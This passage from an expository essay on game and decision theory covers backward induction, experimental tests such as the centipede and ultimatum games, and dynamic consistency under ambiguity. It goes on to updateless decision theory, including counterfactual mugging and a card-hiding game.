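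B could instead punish early cheats and hope that the others notice. Suppose B punishes the first two As, the next fifteen refrain, and the last three cheat unpunished because B's reputation has little value left. B then gets 0 from the first two, 30 from the next fifteen and 3 from the last three, for a total of 33. Selten accepted that the backward-induction argument was valid but found deterrence much more convincing. He wrote that he would use deterrence himself in B's position and would be very surprised if it failed.

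The argument against deterrence requires every A to ignore what B has done. Suppose that fifteen As have cheated and B has punished each one. Under backward induction, the sixteenth A still cheats, believing that B will not punish this time. That A must treat the fifteen punishments as unrelated mistakes. It would be more natural to conclude that B is the sort of player who punishes, and to refrain from cheating.

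In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that very little doubt about the store's preferences is enough to change this result. They supposed that the competitors initially give a small probability to the store being a type that always fights. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight early on, because sharing the market would reveal that it is not that type. If enough towns are left, this can deter entry even when the initial probability is tiny. The solution is still a sequential equilibrium, so every player acts optimally at every point. Backward induction therefore still applies as a way of reasoning, but its conclusion about the chain store depends on complete certainty about the store's preferences.

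### Backward reasoning without perfect information

If players cannot be sure what a surprising move means, a model can allow them any interpretation. *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction* (Catonini and Penta, 2024) examines how much backward induction can still establish under this assumption in games with hidden or simultaneous moves and with uncertainty about payoffs. Its solution concept, backwards rationalizability, removes strategies in rounds. A strategy survives a round if, at every point in the game, it is a best reply to some belief about how the others will continue. These beliefs may only include continuations that survived the earlier rounds.

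The others' past moves don't have to fit with those continuations. A player who sees an unexpected move may treat it as a mistake and still expect sensible play from then on, or may treat it as deliberate. Catonini and Penta therefore describe the attitude behind backward induction as agnostic. They attribute the stricter idea that players never revise their beliefs about each other's strategies to equilibrium, which they think game theorists have conflated with backward induction.

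One of their examples shows how much difference this makes. Player 1 can stay out, which gives player 1 a payoff of 4 and player 2 a payoff of 0, or go in, after which both players move simultaneously. The table omits each player's third option, which the deletion rounds remove.

| | Player 2: f | Player 2: g |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: c** | 2, 3 | 5, 1 |
| **Player 1: d** | 3, 1 | 2, 3 |

The simultaneous part has one Nash equilibrium, in which both players randomise and player 1's expected payoff is 2.75. This is less than the 4 from staying out, so player 1 stays out in the only subgame perfect equilibrium. Under backwards rationalizability, player 1 may also go in and choose c, hoping that player 2 chooses g. If player 2 thought the move was deliberate, they would expect c and answer with f, because going in only makes sense for player 1 as a way to get a payoff of 5. But if player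 2 thought player 1 had gone in by accident, they could expect d, and g is the best reply to d.

For games with perfect information, no relevant ties and no uncertainty about payoffs, backwards rationalizability gives the ordinary backward-induction solution. Catonini and Penta also show that one can compute its predictions by working backwards from the end of a game. They report a result by Andrés Perea that backwards rationalizability assumes that the players are rational and that at every point, however anyone behaved before, there is common belief that everyone will be rational from then on.

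A weaker assumption is that the players commonly believe in rationality only at the start of the game. Catonini and Penta (2022) credit it to Elchanan Ben-Porath in an earlier version of the paper. This assumption does not imply backward induction. In the first centipede game, it allows Bob to draw any conclusion from a surprising first move, including that Ann will probably continue again, and it allows Ann to expect this and continue. Backward induction therefore requires the players to keep believing in each other's future rationality, and Binmore thinks they may lose that belief.

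### How people play

Experiments can test whether real players have this belief. The ultimatum game is the standard experiment closest to the cheating game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Refusing an unfair offer is like punishing A, because it hurts the proposer at the responder's own expense.

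Apt and Simon give a version of the ultimatum game in which the proposer claims a whole number of per cent. If both players care only about their own money, the responder should accept any offer above zero. The responder is indifferent between accepting and rejecting an offer of zero, so there are two subgame perfect equilibria in which neither player randomises. The proposer claims 100 per cent if the responder would accept an offer of zero, and 99 per cent otherwise.

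Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982. They paired 42 economics students in Cologne and gave each pair between 4 and 10 German marks to divide. Seven of the 21 proposers offered an even split, the most common proposal, and the average offer was a little over a third of the money. When the students played again a week later, the average offer fell to slightly under a third, and responders refused more often. Proposers offered far more than the equilibrium prediction, and some responders gave up money to reject a low offer.

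The experimenters could control only how much money people received, and a player's payoff may depend on other things too. A responder who would rather lose a mark than accept an insulting offer is choosing the best available option by refusing it, so the threat to refuse is credible. A proposer who foresees this and offers more is using backward induction successfully. The results count against the combination of backward induction and pure self-interest, but they don't show which of the two assumptions is wrong.

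The centipede game gives more direct evidence about beliefs. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey published the first experimental study of it in 1992, with students from two colleges in Pasadena. Each student played repeatedly, but always against a new opponent. In the four-move version, the first player could take $0.40 and leave $0.10 for the other, and both amounts doubled each time someone passed. They also tested a version with four times as much money and one with six moves.

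| Version | Games | Ended at the first move | Both players always passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four moves | 281 | 7% | 5% |
| Four moves, higher stakes | 100 | 15% | 5% |
| Six moves | 281 | 1% | 1% |

Most games ended in the middle, and players became more likely to stop as the amounts grew. McKelvey and Palfrey explained much of this by supposing that about 5% of players are altruists who always pass. Selfish players then have a reason to pass early on, because their opponents might take them for altruists. This is essentially the explanation Kreps, Wilson, Milgrom and Roberts gave for the chain-store paradox.

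It's also possible that the students couldn't do the reasoning. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij tested this in 2009 with chess players, who are used to thinking several moves ahead. Of the chess players who moved first, 69% stopped immediately, including all the grandmasters. In a separate laboratory experiment, students also played much closer to the equilibrium when their opponents were chess players. The students presumably hadn't become better at backward induction, so this suggests that their beliefs about the opponent made the difference.

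However, Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff found nothing like this when they repeated the test. None of their sixteen grandmasters stopped at the first move. They also had chess players race to 100 by adding small numbers in turn, much like the counting game that Kaminski solves from the end. A player who has worked out the winning numbers in this race can win whatever the opponent believes. Many of the chess players solved it, but those who did were no more likely to stop early in the centipede game. I think this result is the most informative, because it separates the ability to reason backwards from confidence that others will do the same.

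Such data can show whether the beliefs that backward induction requires would be accurate. They cannot show directly how a rational player ought to choose, because a norm of rationality applies to players with particular preferences and beliefs, and people with other preferences or beliefs do not violate it by choosing differently. In McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move game, second players who got to move stopped about 38% of the time, which left the first player with $0.20. A first player who passed once and planned to take the money at the next turn could therefore expect about 0.38 × $0.20 + 0.62 × $1.60, or roughly $1.07, compared with $0.40 for stopping at once. By the ordinary rule of maximising expected payoff, a selfish player who knew how this group behaved should have passed.

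The same limitation applies to people who punish cheating. Someone in B's position may punish for revenge or to deter the next person, in which case the cheating game does not describe their situation. Or they may have the stated payoffs, expect no further games, and punish because it was part of the plan that looked best before A moved. Only the last kind of punisher rejects the rule that a player should judge each choice by what can still happen, and an observer who sees only the punishment cannot tell which kind B is.

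## Updating rules, dynamic consistency and backward induction

People who punish only because punishing was part of the best plan are following a plan they would no longer choose. Players who maximise expected payoff and update by Bayes's rule rarely face this conflict, because a plan that was best at the start usually remains best as they learn more. Players who treat uncertainty differently can face it even in a simple bet on a ball drawn from an urn. They must then follow either the original plan or their revised judgement, and backward induction assumes the latter.

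### Two properties of choice over time

An agent is dynamically consistent if the plan it judges best at the start is still the one it judges best when the time comes to carry it out. Consequentialism, which here is unrelated to the moral theory, is the rule that an agent making a later choice ignores branches that can no longer occur. B follows this rule if, after A cheats, B ignores the branch on which A refrains.

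*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) states both properties as conditions on preferences. Let f and g be plans that give the agent a payoff in every state of the world. Let E be an event the agent may learn about, and let fEg be the plan that gives the same payoff as f if E happens and the same payoff as g otherwise.

- Dynamic consistency: after learning E, the agent weakly prefers f to g exactly when the agent weakly preferred fEg to g beforehand.
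- Consequentialism: if f and g pay the same in every state in E, the agent is indifferent between them after learning E.

In this form, dynamic consistency implies consequentialism. If f and g give the same outcome in every state in E, then fEg equals g, so the agent must be indifferent between f and g after learning E. The definition given first is weaker. It only requires the agent to keep to the plan that was best at the start, so it allows a later choice to depend on branches that can no longer be reached.

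### Why Bayesian players keep to their plans

Suppose a player maximises expected payoff, updates by Bayes's rule and has perfect recall, and hold the other players' strategies fixed. Let I₁ to Iₙ be the information sets at which the player might make a first move, and let s₁ to sₙ be the parts of the strategy s that apply from each of them onwards. The expected payoff of the whole strategy is then

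V(s) = P(I₁) V(s₁ | I₁) + … + P(Iₙ) V(sₙ | Iₙ) + c,

where P(I₁) is the probability that play reaches I₁, V(s₁ | I₁) is the expected payoff after updating on having reached it, and c comes from courses of play in which the player never moves. Each term contains only its own part of the strategy, so the player can maximise the sum by maximising the terms one at a time. This gives the same result as waiting to see which information set play reaches and choosing the best continuation there. The same split works for the player's second moves, third moves and so on, so backward induction finds the best plan.

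In Osborne's example with x, y and z, the strategy "soft unless it was z" was worth 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 7 = 5 at the start. Player 1 can try to improve the 4 without affecting the 7.

The formula also shows when the agreement fails. Without perfect recall, one later information set can belong to two terms, and the player cannot choose separately for each. If P(I₁) is zero, the first term disappears, so the best plan can differ from backward induction at points that play does not reach. The agreement also requires that the probabilities P(I₁) to P(Iₙ) not depend on the player's own strategy. In the cheating game, they do depend on it if A finds out B's strategy and responds to it, so B's two evaluations can conflict even though B updates by Bayes's rule.

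*Ambiguous Persuasion* (2020) traces the consistency of Bayesian agents to Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two plans pay the same outside some event, what they pay outside it should not affect which one the agent prefers. Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Ambiguity-averse agents, who prefer bets with known probabilities, violate the sure-thing principle.

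### A bet that changes the plan

An urn contains one red ball and two others, each black or yellow. The agent knows nothing about how many of the two are black. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent wins 1. Otherwise the agent hears "not yellow", bets on red or black, and wins 1 if the bet is right. The agent judges every option by its lowest probability of winning across the possible urns, a rule economists call maxmin expected utility.

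| The two unknown balls | Plan to bet on red | Plan to bet on black | Red after "not yellow" | Black after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both yellow | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| One of each | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both black | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Worst case** | **1/3** | **2/3** | **1/3** | **0** |

Before the draw, the agent plans to bet on black. This plan wins if the ball is yellow or black. Two of the three balls are yellow or black in every possible urn, so the probability of winning is always 2/3. A plan to bet on red might win with a probability of only 1/3. After hearing "not yellow", the agent updates the probabilities for each urn by Bayes's rule. The lowest probability of winning is now 0 for black, because the urn may contain no black balls, and 1/3 for red, so the agent switches to red.

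The agent changes their mind because the two evaluations of black have different worst cases. Before the draw, an urn without black balls doesn't lower the plan's expected payoff, since it has two yellow balls instead and yellow also wins. Once the agent knows that the ball isn't yellow, that urn is the worst one for a bet on black. For any single urn, the expected payoff still splits into separate terms. But the agent minimises the whole plan's expected payoff across urns, and the urn that minimises the total need not minimise each term.

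The agent can stick to the plan in this case if it uses a different updating rule, which keeps only the urn that made the observation most likely. "Not yellow" was certain if both unknown balls were black, so the agent now gives black a probability of 2/3 and still bets on it. But the same rule fails if yellow loses instead of winning. The agent then plans to bet on red, because red wins with probability 1/3 in every possible urn, while black might have no chance of winning. After "not yellow", the agent again gives black a probability of 2/3 and switches to black.

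No updating rule can satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency in this example. The two versions of the bet differ only in what yellow pays, so consequentialism requires the agent to make the same choice in both after learning that the ball is not yellow, but dynamic consistency requires the agent to stick to its original preference for black in one version and red in the other. Daniel Ellsberg described this pattern of preferences in 1961, and it is common in experiments. *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (2019) lists the known responses: give up dynamic consistency, give up consequentialism, restrict the beliefs that agents may start with, or change how agents evaluate uncertainty that resolves in stages.

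### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

The drawbacks of these responses become clearer if the agent has an earlier choice. Suppose the agent can exchange the urn before the draw for a coin toss that wins 1 with probability 1/2.

- A naive agent expects to carry out the plan to bet on black, values the urn at 2/3 and turns down the coin. After "not yellow", the agent bets on red. By the prior evaluation, this course of action is worth 1/3.
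- A sophisticated agent predicts the switch to red, values the urn at only 1/3 and takes the coin, which is worth 1/2.
- A resolute agent turns down the coin, bets on black as planned and gets the full 2/3.

Sophisticated choice applies backward induction to a single agent by treating the agent at each decision point as a separate player and finding a subgame perfect equilibrium among these players. Robert Strotz proposed the idea in 1955 as consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow. His agents changed their minds because the way they discounted future rewards shifted as time passed, not because of how they updated their beliefs.

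Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, show how badly naive choice can turn out in Strotz's setting. An agent can stop in the first period for a reward of 1/2, in the second for 2/3, in the third for 3/4, and so on. In each period the agent counts only rewards from that period and the next. A naive agent always plans to stop in the next period, where the reward is larger, so it never stops and gets nothing. A sophisticated agent does better but has two subgame perfect equilibria. It prefers to wait if it expects to stop in the next period, and to stop now otherwise, so it may plan to stop in every odd period, which earns 1/2, or in every even period, which earns 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter regard this lack of a unique answer as a further reason to avoid inconsistent discounting.

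Philosophers and economists disagree about which chooser is rational when the inconsistency comes from attitudes to uncertainty. Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that rational choice requires both consequentialism and dynamic consistency, and that the two together lead to expected utility. On his view, none of the three choosers is fully rational, because all start from preferences a rational agent would not have.

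Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, replied that it is a mistake to impose consequentialism on agents who do not maximise expected utility. Such an agent cares about risks in combination, so a risk the agent has already run can still matter. In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. After she tosses the coin, the losing child asks for another toss, pointing out that the mother still prefers a toss to giving the treat away outright. If she ignored the first toss, she would have to agree each time and would never hand over the treat. It seems reasonable for her to answer that the child has already had a fair chance.

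Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in 1990 on different grounds from Machina's. Machina's agent prefers black after "not yellow" because the chance of yellow was part of the risk. McClennen's agent may be tempted by red but cooperates with the earlier self who made the plan, since both selves do better if they can rely on each other. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) questions whether people are psychologically able to do this. Sophisticated choice doesn't have this problem, because no later self has a reason to depart from a subgame perfect equilibrium. Resolute choice also makes plans harder to compute, since the best move at a point may depend on parts of the tree that can't be reached from it.

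Sophisticated choice is awkward too, because the agent would pay not to receive free information. If they had to bet before hearing anything about the ball, they would choose black and have a worst case of 2/3. If they hear "not yellow" first, they bet on red, which is worth 1/3 under the prior evaluation. Marciano Siniscalchi has defended such agents, as Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji (2020) report in *Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players*. On his account, the agent does value the information but would pay to avoid the freedom to act on it later.

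A resolute agent's justification for betting on black at the last moment seems to depend on whether the lost chance of yellow still matters. If it doesn't, the agent is choosing a worst case of 0 over one of 1/3. B is in a similar position when punishing A, except that a reputation for resoluteness could change what A does, but cannot change which ball is drawn.

### How people choose under ambiguity

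Experimenters can use the urn to test whether ambiguity-averse people give up consequentialism or dynamic consistency. Subjects choose a bet before and after the announcement "not yellow", in one version where yellow wins and another where it loses. Ambiguity-averse subjects who make the same bet after the announcement in both versions satisfy consequentialism but violate dynamic consistency, while those who keep to their original plans, which differ between the versions, are dynamically consistent but violate consequentialism.

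Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012), in *A dynamic Ellsberg urn experiment*, ran such a test and found that more subjects followed consequentialism than dynamic consistency, especially among the ambiguity-averse. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism* reports a similar pattern. In that experiment, 42% of subjects were ambiguity-neutral, and about two thirds of these satisfied both properties. Around a third of all subjects were ambiguity-averse. Most of them followed consequentialism, and violations of dynamic consistency were about twice as common as violations of consequentialism.

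These tests alone cannot show whether a subject who switches bets is naive or sophisticated. Researchers also need to know whether the subject foresaw the switch. Georgalos combined a test for violations with a test of whether the violations were part of a conscious plan, and rejected Bayesian updating for more than half of the subjects. Of those who were not neutral towards ambiguity, most were sophisticated, a few were naive and very few were resolute.

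Other experiments have used choices about money over time. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, added a myopic type to the usual three. In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, subjects divided a sum of money twice, each time before a chance event with unknown probabilities. A significant share showed no inconsistency, because they were resolute or sophisticated, or maximised expected utility. Myopic behaviour was slightly more common when the money was hypothetical. The shares of each type probably depend a good deal on the task, but Georgalos's result suggests that many ambiguity-averse people apply backward induction to their own later choices.

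### What several ambiguity-averse players can have in common

In games, players may also be uncertain about each other. Ellis (2018), in *On Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Games*, examines games in which all players learn private information, called their type, and then move at the same time. He considers three properties: dynamic consistency, consequentialism, and common ex ante behaviour, which means that before learning their types all players evaluate uncertainty in the same way, even if they want different outcomes. Ellis proves that if players have all three and regard every combination of types as possible, they cannot be ambiguity-averse about each other's types and must act as if they maximised expected utility over those types.

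A player who judges by the worst case has a set of prior probability distributions instead of a single one. To be both dynamically consistent and consequentialist, the player must have a rectangular set, which means that combining any probability they consider possible for an observation with any belief they might hold after it gives a distribution that is also in the set. If all players share one set, it must be rectangular for every player's private information at once. All the distributions in the set must then assign the same probabilities to types, so ambiguity can remain only about facts that nobody's type reveals.

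Any two of the three properties are compatible. Ellis also shows that the result holds when players share a set of priors but differ in how cautious they are, at least for one widely used family of preferences. This suggests that the problem comes from the players' shared view of the uncertainty rather than a shared attitude to it.

Ellis adds that consequentialism may be less attractive after surprising moves. To interpret such a move, a player may consider what the opponent gave up, which means using parts of the tree that can no longer occur. Player 2 does this in Catonini and Penta's example when reasoning that player 1 must have gone in to get the payoff of 5.

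### Keeping the plan by changing the update

Hanany and colleagues keep dynamic consistency and let updating depend on the plan. They evaluate a set of strategies σ by

V(σ) = Σ μ(π) φ(U(σ, π)),

where each π is a possible probability distribution over the unknown facts, μ(π) is the probability that π is the right one, and U(σ, π) is the expected payoff if it is. A curved function φ, which rises more and more slowly, makes the player averse to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the formula gives ordinary expected payoff.

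Their solution concept, sequential optimality, requires each player's strategy to be best at the start and at every information set, given the other players' strategies and some belief about how play got there. It makes no assumption about how these beliefs arise. But the authors prove that any strategies that meet the requirement also meet it with beliefs that follow an updating rule they call the smooth rule.

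Suppose the agent thinks the urn's two unknown balls are either both yellow or both black, with probability 1/2 each, and let φ(x) = −e^(−3x). The plans to bet on black and to bet on red both win with an average probability of 2/3. The black plan wins with probability 2/3 in either case, while the red plan wins with probability 1 if the unknown balls are yellow and 1/3 if they are black, so an ambiguity-averse agent plans to bet on black. Once the agent learns that the drawn ball is not yellow, Bayes's rule gives a probability of 1/4 that the unknown balls are yellow, and with that belief the agent would switch to red.

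The smooth rule multiplies each Bayesian weight by φ′(value of the plan before the observation) / φ′(value of the plan after it), where φ′ is the slope of φ. In the urn without black balls, the value of the plan falls from 2/3 to 0, so the factor is e^(−2), or about 0.14. In the urn with two black balls, the value stays at 2/3, so the factor is 1. After rescaling, the probability of the urn without black balls is about 4%, and the agent still prefers to bet on black.

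With this rule, subgame perfection still has a counterpart, sequential optimality, which is stronger. If players share the same initial beliefs, sequential optimality implies subgame perfection, adapted to ambiguity-averse preferences. Under a slightly stronger version of the smooth rule, it is enough to check deviations one move at a time, as in the one-shot deviation principle. Every finite game in this framework, which requires perfect recall, has a solution, whatever the players' degree of ambiguity aversion.

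Sequential optimality still rules out non-credible threats. In an example that Hanany and colleagues adapt from Joseph Greenberg, two small countries negotiate and a large country wants them to make peace. Peace gives 5 to the small country that the large country favours and 4 to the other. If either walks out, the large country cannot tell which one did. It can stay neutral, which gives each small country 6, or punish one, which gives that country 0 and the other 10. Together, the small countries get only 9 from peace but at least 10 if talks fail, so if they are ambiguity-neutral and have the same beliefs, at least one will always want to walk out.

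The large country can change this by letting its choice of target depend on an event whose probability nobody knows. Each small country then fears that it would be the target. If both are sufficiently ambiguity-averse, each prefers a payoff of at least 4 from peace to a gamble that might yield 0, so both stay and make peace.

The threat's credibility depends on the large country's payoffs. The large country gets 1 for punishing the country that walked out, 0 for punishing the other one, and x for staying neutral. If x is above 1, it would never punish, and sequential optimality rules out peace. Ordinary subgame perfection does not rule it out, because no subgame starts after the talks fail. If x is between 1/2 and 1, the threat works only if the large country blames one small country when the event occurs and the other when it doesn't, although the event has nothing to do with who walked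 out. A stricter version of sequential optimality, which adapts Kreps and Wilson's consistency condition, excludes such beliefs and allows peace only if x is at most 1/2.

The drawback is that a player's beliefs about the world depend on what the player planned to do and on payoffs that are no longer available. In the urn example, the announcement "not yellow" carries the same information whatever yellow would have paid, yet the agent's conclusions about the number of black balls vary with that payoff. Siniscalchi objects that ambiguity should depend only on information. Hanany and colleagues reply that an analyst who has fixed a player's beliefs at an information set can analyse the game from that point on without looking at any other part of it.

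Dynamically consistent players may also be hard to tell apart from Bayesian ones. In the preliminary draft *Dynamic Semi-Consistency*, Bade (2016) argues that players who follow through with all their best plans behave in a game like expected-utility maximisers who may start from different beliefs. For example, an agent who bets on black in the urn acts like a Bayesian who thinks black is more likely than red. An observer could tell them apart only by also seeing the agent bet on red in the version where yellow loses.

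Bade's own proposal requires dynamic consistency only for plans that do not involve randomising. If an urn holds ten red and black balls in unknown proportion, an agent who tosses a coin to decide which colour to bet on wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains. But if the toss selects black, the agent then faces a bet on black with an unknown probability of winning. An agent who disliked that bet before the toss must accept it to keep to the plan, despite having learned nothing about the urn. Bade's agents do not change their preferences after the toss, so their behaviour in games can differ from that of Bayesian players, but they give up some plans that looked best at the start.

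### Restricting the beliefs that players start with

Allowing only rectangular sets of priors also makes it possible to keep both properties and Bayesian updating. Pahlke (2022), in *Dynamic consistency in incomplete information games with multiple priors*, describes how players can form such sets by taking the structure of the game into account. They all start from the same ambiguous information about types, and each forms their own rectangular set. They behave consistently, so Pahlke can extend sequential equilibrium and the credibility test to games with several stages. By Ellis's theorem, the players cannot all have the same set if they are to remain ambiguity-averse about each other's types.

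The urn example shows the drawback of this restriction. The original beliefs allow the probability of yellow to be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of red after "not yellow" to be anything from 1/3 to 1. To make the set rectangular, we have to allow every combination of the two, including yellow with probability 0 and red with probability 1 after "not yellow", which would mean that all three balls are red. A plan to bet on black then has a worst case of 0, while the worst case for a plan to bet on red is still 1/3. The agent plans red and later bets on red, so the conflict disappears. But the agent now takes seriously an urn that they know to be impossible, and no longer sees that betting on black would win with probability 2/3 in every possible urn.

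### Consistent planning between players

If players keep consequentialism and ordinary updating, they must give up dynamic consistency. Jürgen Eichberger, Simon Grant and David Kelsey take this approach by applying Strotz's consistent planning to games. According to *Ambiguity attitudes and self-confirming equilibrium in sequential games* (Battigalli, Catonini and colleagues, 2019), Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey combine consistent planning with a generalised form of Bayesian updating and with Choquet expected utility, in which a player's weights on an event and its opposite need not add up to 1. Players can still use backward induction as a procedure, predicting their own later moves and choosing the best current move in response. But the resulting strategy need not be the best one from the start of the game, or even from later points.

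Hanany and colleagues give a clear example of the loss. Player 1 can leave or stay, and player 2 has one of three types. If player 1 stays and player 2 is of type I or II, player 1 later chooses between u and d without knowing which of these two types player 2 is. The table shows player 1's payoffs.

| Player 2's type | Leave | Stay, then choose d | Stay, then choose u or d with equal probability |
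|---|---|---|---|
| I | −0.05 | 0 | 0.5 |
| II | 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 |
| III | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

Staying and choosing d yields 0.05 more than leaving, whatever player 2's type. But if player 1 updates by Bayes's rule, the later choice looks ambiguous, and player 1 hedges by randomising equally between u and d. At the start, player 1 foresees this and is unsure whether staying is still worthwhile. In the only solution that passes every single-move check with Bayesian updating, player 1 therefore leaves with positive probability. Under sequential optimality, player 1 instead stays and chooses d.

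Battigalli and colleagues use consistent planning to study self-confirming equilibrium, in which players' beliefs about others may be wrong as long as nothing they experience contradicts them. For players who maximise expected utility, the game tree and the table of strategies give the same equilibria, provided players learn the same things about each other in both. With ambiguity aversion, the tree and the table can give different outcomes, because a player who chooses from the table in effect commits to a whole strategy.

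Ambiguity aversion doesn't change what B does in the cheating game, because B faces no uncertainty once A has cheated. But it can change what A does if A has no experience of B's reply. Suppose A thinks there is a 1/4 probability that everyone in B's position punishes and a 3/4 probability that nobody does. An ambiguity-neutral A expects 3 × 3/4 = 2.25 from cheating and so cheats. An A who judges by the worst case refrains, never sees what B would have done, and so has no reason to change this belief. B can therefore benefit from A's fear of punishment even if B has no intention of punishing. Battigalli and colleagues prove that in games like this one, where nobody moves more than once, greater ambiguity aversion never removes a self-confirming equilibrium and may add new ones.

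## What it means for an agent not to update

A player whose revised beliefs favour a different plan from the one it first chose can change the updating rule, as Hanany and colleagues propose, or start with different beliefs. A more radical response is to stop using revised beliefs to make choices. An updateless agent judges whole strategies by its prior beliefs, picks the best one, and does what that strategy prescribes for its present observation. Even if it maximises expected payoff and has no aversion to ambiguity, it will choose differently from an updating agent in some problems.

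### The rule

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed the idea, later known as updateless decision theory (UDT), in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. Dai describes the agent as a computer program that receives an input x, containing all its memories and perceptions, and returns an output. The world is a larger program that runs the agent's program at one or more points. To choose an output, the agent considers how the world would go if its program returned each possible output on x. If the world runs the program on x in two places, the choice affects both.

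Dai revised the theory in 2010, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out both versions as formulas. In slightly simpler notation, the revised version works as follows. Let f be a strategy, which gives an action f(x) for every observation x the agent might make. Let h be a complete history of the world, U(h) the agent's payoff in it, and P(h | f) the prior probability of h if the agent's strategy is f. The value of the strategy is

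EU(f) = Σ P(h | f) U(h),

where the sum runs over all possible histories. The agent finds the strategy f* with the highest value and, on observing x, does f*(x). Dai leaves open how the agent arrives at the probabilities and assumes that it has a "mathematical intuition" that supplies them.

An updateless agent still uses its observation x as an input to the last step. For example, someone who follows the strategy "cross if the road is clear, otherwise wait" has to look at the road. But the agent doesn't use x to change the probabilities by which it compares strategies. The sum still includes histories in which the agent never observes x, whereas a Bayesian agent would rule these out.

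In most situations this makes no difference, as one of Dai's examples shows. An urn contains five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the program states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. The best strategy is always to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. The program therefore states 4/9 after one red ball is drawn and 3/8 after two, as a Bayesian would.

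The program can find these numbers without updating. The number it states after a first red ball affects its score only in histories that begin with a red ball, and the second ball is also red in 4/9 of those. Every other history adds the same amount to the sum whatever number the program states, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The LessWrong contributor cousin_it likewise observes in *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) that possibilities the choice cannot affect add only a constant.

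The two kinds of agent can differ when the response to x also affects what happens in histories where the agent does not observe x.

### Choosing single actions or whole strategies

In Dai's 2009 version of updateless decision theory, the agent chooses the action with the highest prior expected payoff for each observation separately, rather than comparing whole strategies. To do that, it needs some belief about what it would do after other observations, and this belief can keep it from switching to a better strategy that requires changing several actions at once.

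LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which someone flips a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose the agent sees heads and believes that it would have taken $10 after tails, whatever it does now. Taking $10 would then pay $10 and taking $20 would pay nothing, so it takes $10. It can reason the same way after tails, which makes the original belief correct. The 2010 version of the theory instead compares the four complete strategies. Taking $20 in both cases pays $20, taking $10 in both pays $10, and the other two pay nothing, so the agent always takes $20.

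In *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, Dai gives an example in which two copies of an agent receive different inputs, 1 and 2, and do well only if they choose different outputs, A and B. Each copy can reason that the other thinks as it does, but this suggests that they will choose the same output. If each instead searches for a strategy that covers both inputs, both can find "A on 1, B on 2" and do their part. The reverse strategy is equally good, so the copies must also break the tie in the same way, which is easy for two runs of one program but would be harder for two different agents.

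### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) gives the standard example of a conflict between updateless and Bayesian choice. Omega, an honest and very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega explains the setup and asks for the money.

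Before the toss, a strategy of paying is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950,

and a strategy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing. The updateless agent pays, because its observation doesn't remove the heads branch from the sum. An agent that updates in the ordinary way refuses.

The strategy of paying can be better even if Omega predicts only slightly better than chance. If Omega predicts correctly with probability a, paying is worth 5,000a − 50 on average and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − a), so paying is better whenever a is above 0.505.

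However, judging from before the toss justifies paying only if the agent also treats the prediction as depending on its strategy. LessWrong's entry illustrates this with an agent that follows causal decision theory and so counts only the effects its choice would cause. This agent would commit to paying before Omega examines it. Once Omega has made its prediction, the agent would refuse to commit, even if nobody has seen the coin yet, because the commitment can no longer cause a better prediction. Updateless decision theory therefore combines prior evaluation with a particular view of what depends on the agent's choice. B also needed both in the cheating game, where punishing was the better plan only if A's move depended on B's strategy.

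The updateless agent resembles McClennen's resolute chooser, who sticks to a plan that no longer looks attractive, but the updateless agent need not have made one. Nesov stipulates that the agent first hears of the deal after the coin has landed, so it has had no chance to plan or promise anything. An updateless agent acts on the strategy it would have chosen if it had considered the deal beforehand.

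### A game about keeping a secret

A similar conflict can arise with an opponent less strange than Omega, one who is merely good at guessing. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a game in which Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low. She may show it to Bob, who then states a probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high, so he does best by stating what he believes. He is in another room and can't read Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she reasons.

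Suppose Alice sees a low card. If she shows it, Bob states 0 and she loses nothing, whereas she loses something if she hides it. By conditional evaluation, she should therefore show it. But if Alice always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she has a high card, for an expected loss of $0.50. If she never shows her card, Bob learns nothing and states 1/2, and she loses only $0.25 each time, so the updateless Alice keeps her low card hidden.

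There are also strategies in between. Suppose Alice always hides a high card and hides a low card with probability r. A hidden card is then high with probability 1/(1 + r), which is what Bob states, and Alice's expected loss is

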